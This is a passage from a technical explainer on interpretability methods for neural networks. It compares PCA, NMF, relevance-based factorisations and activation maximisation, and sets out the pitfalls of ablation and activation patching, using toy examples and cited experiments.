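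Working from similarities can give misleading results when the underlying directions overlap. In the made-up layer, f1 and f2 each have a dot product of 5 with themselves and 1 with each other. In W, the rows for f1 alone and f2 alone must also have a dot product of 1, so they have to share at least one dimension, as (2.24, 0) and (0.45, 2.19) do. The second row would seem to contain some of the first feature, although the input contains none. Ordinary NMF on the activations avoids this mistake because it allows the factors themselves to overlap.

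*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares networks by training one set of features for several image models at once. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into coefficients on the shared features. The researchers can then choose one feature and optimise an image for each model. Differences between these images may show how the models represent the same concept, but they may also arise because optimised images work better on some models than on others. CoinRun is an extreme example of this problem.

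## What each method reveals and what it misses

A factorisation summarises how neurons vary together over a chosen set of inputs, while activation maximisation searches for an input that maximises one function, among all the inputs the search can reach. Because a factorisation's error is summed over all the rows, a pattern in one row out of 100,000 usually has almost no effect on the factors. Activation maximisation might still produce an input that shows this pattern, because the search doesn't depend on how often the pattern occurs.

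| | Factorisation | Activation maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | inputs, a layer, a rank and a constraint | a neuron or direction, a starting point and limits on the input |
| What comes out | k directions, and the amount of each in every input | one or more inputs with a high activation |
| Dependence on data | strong: other inputs can give other factors | none in the basic method, but constraints that make pictures realistic often come from real images |
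| Dependence on the optimiser | none for PCA unless eigenvalues are tied; NMF, k-means and SAEs depend on the starting point | strong: the start, the constraints and the number of steps all affect the picture |
| Typical error | merges things that occur together and misses things that are rare or absent | shows noise, or only one of several things that activate the target |

### A neuron that never fires

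Neither PCA nor NMF can return a factor that includes a ReLU neuron whose output is zero on every input in the table. The neuron's column in A is all zeros, and so is its row in PCA's covariance matrix C. For that neuron, the equation Cv = λv becomes 0 = λvⱼ, so its weight vⱼ is zero in every component that has any variance. In NMF, the update rule multiplies the neuron's weight by an entry of AᵀU that is also zero, so the weight becomes zero in the first update.

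Activation maximisation may find an input that triggers a neuron even when no image in the dataset does. For example, a neuron might compute z = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5 from three pixels between 0 and 1, then apply a ReLU, which outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose no image in the dataset has pixels bright enough to make z positive. If a search maximises the neuron's output starting with every pixel at 0.5, then z = −1, where the ReLU is flat, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. If the search maximises z instead, every pixel has a gradient of 1 and the search reaches (1, 1, 1), where the neuron outputs 0.5. This proves that some image activates the neuron, but not that the network will ever receive such an image.

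The alternative is to add the missing kind of input to the table. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) applied PCA and NMF to the activations of five image classifiers on ordinary photographs and on versions altered to produce a chosen wrong answer. The attacks introduced new factors and changed existing ones, with more effect in deeper layers. In the last layers examined in ResNet50 and MobileNet, the cosine similarity between original and attacked activations fell to nearly 0.2 for two kinds of attack. Factors from ordinary photographs alone would describe these activations poorly.

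### Two neurons that always fire together

Suppose one neuron detects wheels, another detects windows, and the only pictures with either are pictures of cars. The rows of the table are (1, 1) for cars and (0, 0) for everything else, so a single factor, (1, 1), reproduces them exactly. Maximising each neuron separately gives one picture of wheels and one of windows, because the search can build a wheel without a car. Maximising the factor is less predictable, because its dot product is the sum of the two activations. The picture could show a car or many wheels.

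PCA can lose the distinction between two features even when they are imperfectly correlated. Suppose a wheel neuron and a window neuron each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is r. PCA's components then have variances of 1 + r and 1 − r. At r = 0.95, the component in which both neurons rise together has 97.5% of the variance, so a researcher who kept only enough components to explain 95% would drop the difference between wheels and windows. Adding bicycles and houses to the dataset would lower r and restore that difference.

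Whether the merged factor is a mistake depends on what it is used for. It is a fair summary of how the layer represents cars, but it would not help predict the layer's response to a house.

### One neuron with two uses

Suppose one neuron responds to both cat faces and cars, a second to fur and a third to metal. A cat image produces the activations (1, 1, 0) and a car image produces (1, 0, 1). The only exact solution for NMF with k = 2 is these two vectors, apart from their order and length. NMF therefore separates the first neuron's two uses by which other neuron is active with it.

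Maximising the first neuron's activation usually shows only one of the things it responds to. If cat faces can raise its activation to 5 and cars only to 4, even a perfect search returns a cat face. Optimising several images together and rewarding differences between them may also produce a car, as *Feature Visualization* found for a similar unit.

The factorisation separates cats from cars only because the other neurons respond differently to them. If cats and cars both gave (1, 0, 0), no factorisation of this layer could separate them, and neither could any later layer that depended on this layer alone.

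A factor can also have several uses, which its strongest examples may not reveal. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) describes a direction in GPT-2 Small whose top examples were mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, along with surnames beginning with H. Neither pattern explained the inputs with medium activations.

### A direction that later layers ignore

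Suppose a layer has two neurons and its output is the value of neuron 2. Four inputs give the activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Neuron 1 has a variance of 4 and neuron 2 has a variance of 0.25, so the first principal component is neuron 1, with 94% of the variance. If neuron 1 separated indoor scenes from outdoor ones, its pictures and top examples could be clear. But changing neuron 1 would not affect the output. Keeping only the first component would preserve 94% of the variance but set neuron 2 to its average, so the output would be 0.5 for every input.

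PCA and activation maximisation miss this because neither depends on the layers after the one under study. A property is *present* in a layer if the activations vary with it, and the network *uses* it if that variation changes the output. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call a direction *disconnected* if no change along it can affect the output, as with neuron 1 here. They call it *dormant* if its values on the data make almost no difference to the output but other values would. The silent neuron above is dormant if later layers respond to it.

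In large language models, the directions along which activations vary most can differ greatly from the directions the model uses most. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, projected GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their leading principal components and measured perplexity, which is a score for how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 47 is equivalent to guessing among 47 equally likely tokens.

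| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| all 768 | 100% | 47 |

Very large activations probably explain much of this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single component accounted for about 93% of the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-160M, but only 4% to 5% in untrained copies of the model. After the model's final normalisation step, the first component's share was 6%. If a few very large activations account for most of the variance, the remaining 5% can contain nearly everything that distinguishes ordinary tokens.

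Salfati proposes that the importance of a direction is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. To measure sensitivity, Salfati added a little noise along each of the 768 components and found about the same effect for all of them. Salfati concludes that importance is spread widely, but the formula implies the opposite, because if sensitivity is equal everywhere, importance must be as concentrated as variance. The perplexities show that it is not, so the average response to small amounts of noise is evidently a poor measure of how much the model depends on a direction.

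Low-variance components are not always important. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) trained simple classifiers on the leading components of ResNet-18's activations. In the second half of the network, components with only 20% to 40% of the variance were enough for 90% of the classification accuracy. The remaining components added little accuracy, although they held most of the variance. These classifiers measure what information is present in the activations, which may differ from what ResNet-18 uses.

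### Testing for use

Steering, ablation and patching can all test whether a network uses a direction. Ablation removes the activation along the direction or fixes it at its average, and patching replaces it with the value from a run on another input. In the two-neuron example, ablating neuron 1 doesn't change the output, while ablating neuron 2 makes it constant. The edits that made the CoinRun agent run into buzzsaws were ablations. The deletion scores for CRAFT and FACE also measure the effect of removal. Mikriukov and colleagues found that only some components of the change in activations were responsible for an adversarial attack's success.

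A factorisation can also take later layers into account from the start. Hilton and colleagues did this by applying NMF to attributions instead of activations. Bushnaq and colleagues' Local Interaction Basis starts with PCA, drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest to equal variance. It then applies a singular value decomposition to the gradients of the next layer's features with respect to these directions, collected over all inputs. This removes directions with no effect on the next layer and scales the others by the size of their effect.

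The new method worked on small networks. In the middle layer of five transformers trained on modular addition, PCA returned about 14 features that had no apparent effect on the output, compared with 3 for the new method. In a small image classifier, the new method found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, which PCA had spread over several. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct group raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the classifier uses it. But in GPT-2 Small, the new directions were no easier to interpret than principal components.

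### Principal relevant component analysis

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces principal relevant component analysis (PRCA). PRCA keeps the mathematics of PCA but replaces variance with relevance, an estimate of how much a direction contributes to a chosen output. For each input, it needs the activation vector a and a context vector c, which describes how the output responds to each neuron.

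The attribution method determines c. If attribution is activation times gradient, c is the gradient. With integrated gradients, c is the average gradient as the activations rise from zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among the neurons of each layer in proportion to their contributions. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and receives a share Rⱼ, then cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ.

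For a direction v of length 1, the relevance is

(v · a)(v · c)

which is the amount of the direction in the input times the output's response to it. Over a full set of orthogonal directions, these values add up to a · c, the relevance of the whole layer. PRCA looks for the k directions with the highest average relevance:

maximise E[(Vᵀa) · (Vᵀc)] subject to VᵀV = I

The solution is the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the matrix

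Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ]

Each eigenvalue is twice the average relevance of its direction. If c equals a, Σ is 2E[aaᵀ] and PRCA becomes PCA without centring. Otherwise, an eigenvalue can be negative, which means that its direction contributes negatively to the output on average.

In the two-neuron example, the gradient is (0, 1) for every input and the average activation vector is (0, 0.5). The only non-zero entry of Σ is a 1 for neuron 2. PRCA therefore returns neuron 2, with an average relevance of 0.5, which is the average output. PCA returns neuron 1, with or without centring.

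Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA on 50 ImageNet classes and seven scene classes. For each class, they collected activations at 20 random positions in each of 500 training images and kept only one direction. They traced its relevance back to the image, removed patches from most to least relevant, and measured how quickly the class score fell. Lower numbers in the table mean a faster fall. Shapley values, an attribution method, average a feature's effect over many combinations of other features.

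| Classifier and attribution method | Whole layer | Random direction | Most relevant channel | PCA | PRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, first version, LRP | 5.97 | 9.28 | 7.67 | 7.92 | 5.36 |
| VGG16, second version, LRP | 4.98 | 8.22 | 6.81 | 6.45 | 4.91 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.75 | 5.46 | 4.55 | 6.64 | 3.84 |
| VGG16, first version, Shapley | 5.30 | 8.82 | 7.30 | 6.07 | 5.75 |
| VGG16, second version, Shapley | 4.98 | 8.06 | 6.93 | 5.85 | 5.56 |
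| ResNet18 (scenes), LRP | 3.60 | 4.81 | 3.98 | 3.89 | 3.80 |

PRCA gave the best single direction in every row, although its lead over PCA was small with Shapley values and negligible on ResNet18, where the error bars reached 0.42. On NFNet-F0, PCA did worse than a random direction. Its first component had an average relevance of −2.22, so the most prominent pattern in the layer was evidence against the class.

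A related method from the same paper divides the activation space into several relevant subspaces. In VGG16, one of four subspaces for the class "carton" responded to Chinese-character watermarks, which were common in training photographs of cartons. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the images of other, similar objects reduced accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the watermark subspace's unusually high relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the watermarks than a heat map would be.

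PRCA can still include a neuron that the network ignores. If neuron 1 in the example takes the values 0 and 4 instead of −2 and 2, its variance is the same and it still has no effect on the output. But its average is now 2, so

Σ = [0, 2; 2, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The leading eigenvector is (0.62, 0.79), a mixture of both neurons. Its average relevance is 1.28, although the output averages only 0.5, and the direction at right angles to it has −0.78. The experiments contain a similar excess. With Shapley values on the first VGG16, PRCA's single direction had a relevance of 44.69, compared with 17.22 for the whole layer. Chormai and colleagues suggest that PRCA leaves out signals that inhibit the class. The example shows that an excess can also arise when nothing in the network inhibits the output.

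PRCA can also miss a direction that the network uses on every input, because it averages positive and negative relevance. If the direction raises the score by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average relevance is zero.

### Effects outside the normal range

Direct interventions can mislead too, because they may create activations that the network never produces by itself. In the made-up layer, for example, removing f1 from an input that contained only f2 left neuron 1 at −0.4, which a ReLU layer cannot output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that such activations may be harmless, but can also affect behaviour by switching on hidden pathways that are inactive on natural inputs.

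Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input x, their activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, which equals x. Neuron 1 is disconnected from the output, neuron 2 is dormant and neuron 3 carries the signal. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on x = 5, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The variation in neuron 1 has pushed neuron 2 away from zero, so the direction appears to carry the input even though neurons 1 and 2 contribute nothing to the output in normal use.

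They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to", where the next word should be "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one direction in an MLP layer that would reverse the model's choice of name. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer slightly increased it. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, which should have made no difference, the effect fell to 13.5%. In the residual stream, however, they found a direction that further experiments confirmed was part of the model's normal computation.

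The interpretation is disputed. One can also describe the MLP result as two active directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their argument predicts such pairs in many MLP layers. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that Wu and colleagues reject the dormant-pathway explanation.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compare the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation vector at the same place. To a first approximation, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect, as in PRCA. On film reviews in the model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. DAS training normally keeps rewarding larger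 effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of replacing the entire input instead, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across 14 models.

PCA and NMF choose their factors without measuring any intervention, so they have no built-in tendency to exaggerate effects. But selecting the best result afterwards can still exaggerate them. The steering scores for semi-NMF, for example, used the best of several strengths for each factor. Comparing a factor's effect with the effect of patching the whole vector would show whether the factor's effect is larger than anything the layer normally produces.

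Another check limits what the intervention can switch on. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, holds later neurons within the range they have in natural runs with the same output and measures how much of the effect disappears. Liu also planted pathways in language models and made sure these pathways were inactive on every test prompt. On a task about gender, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes then depended mainly on the planted pathways. Ordinary models may contain fewer such pathways, so these percentages don't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice.

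An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Makelov and colleagues point out that a feature may be represented in more than one place, or that normally inactive components may take over when researchers change it. Ablating one direction could then leave the output unchanged even though the network normally relies on that direction. Ablating several candidate directions together can reveal these backups, but a larger change is also more likely to push the activations outside their normal range.
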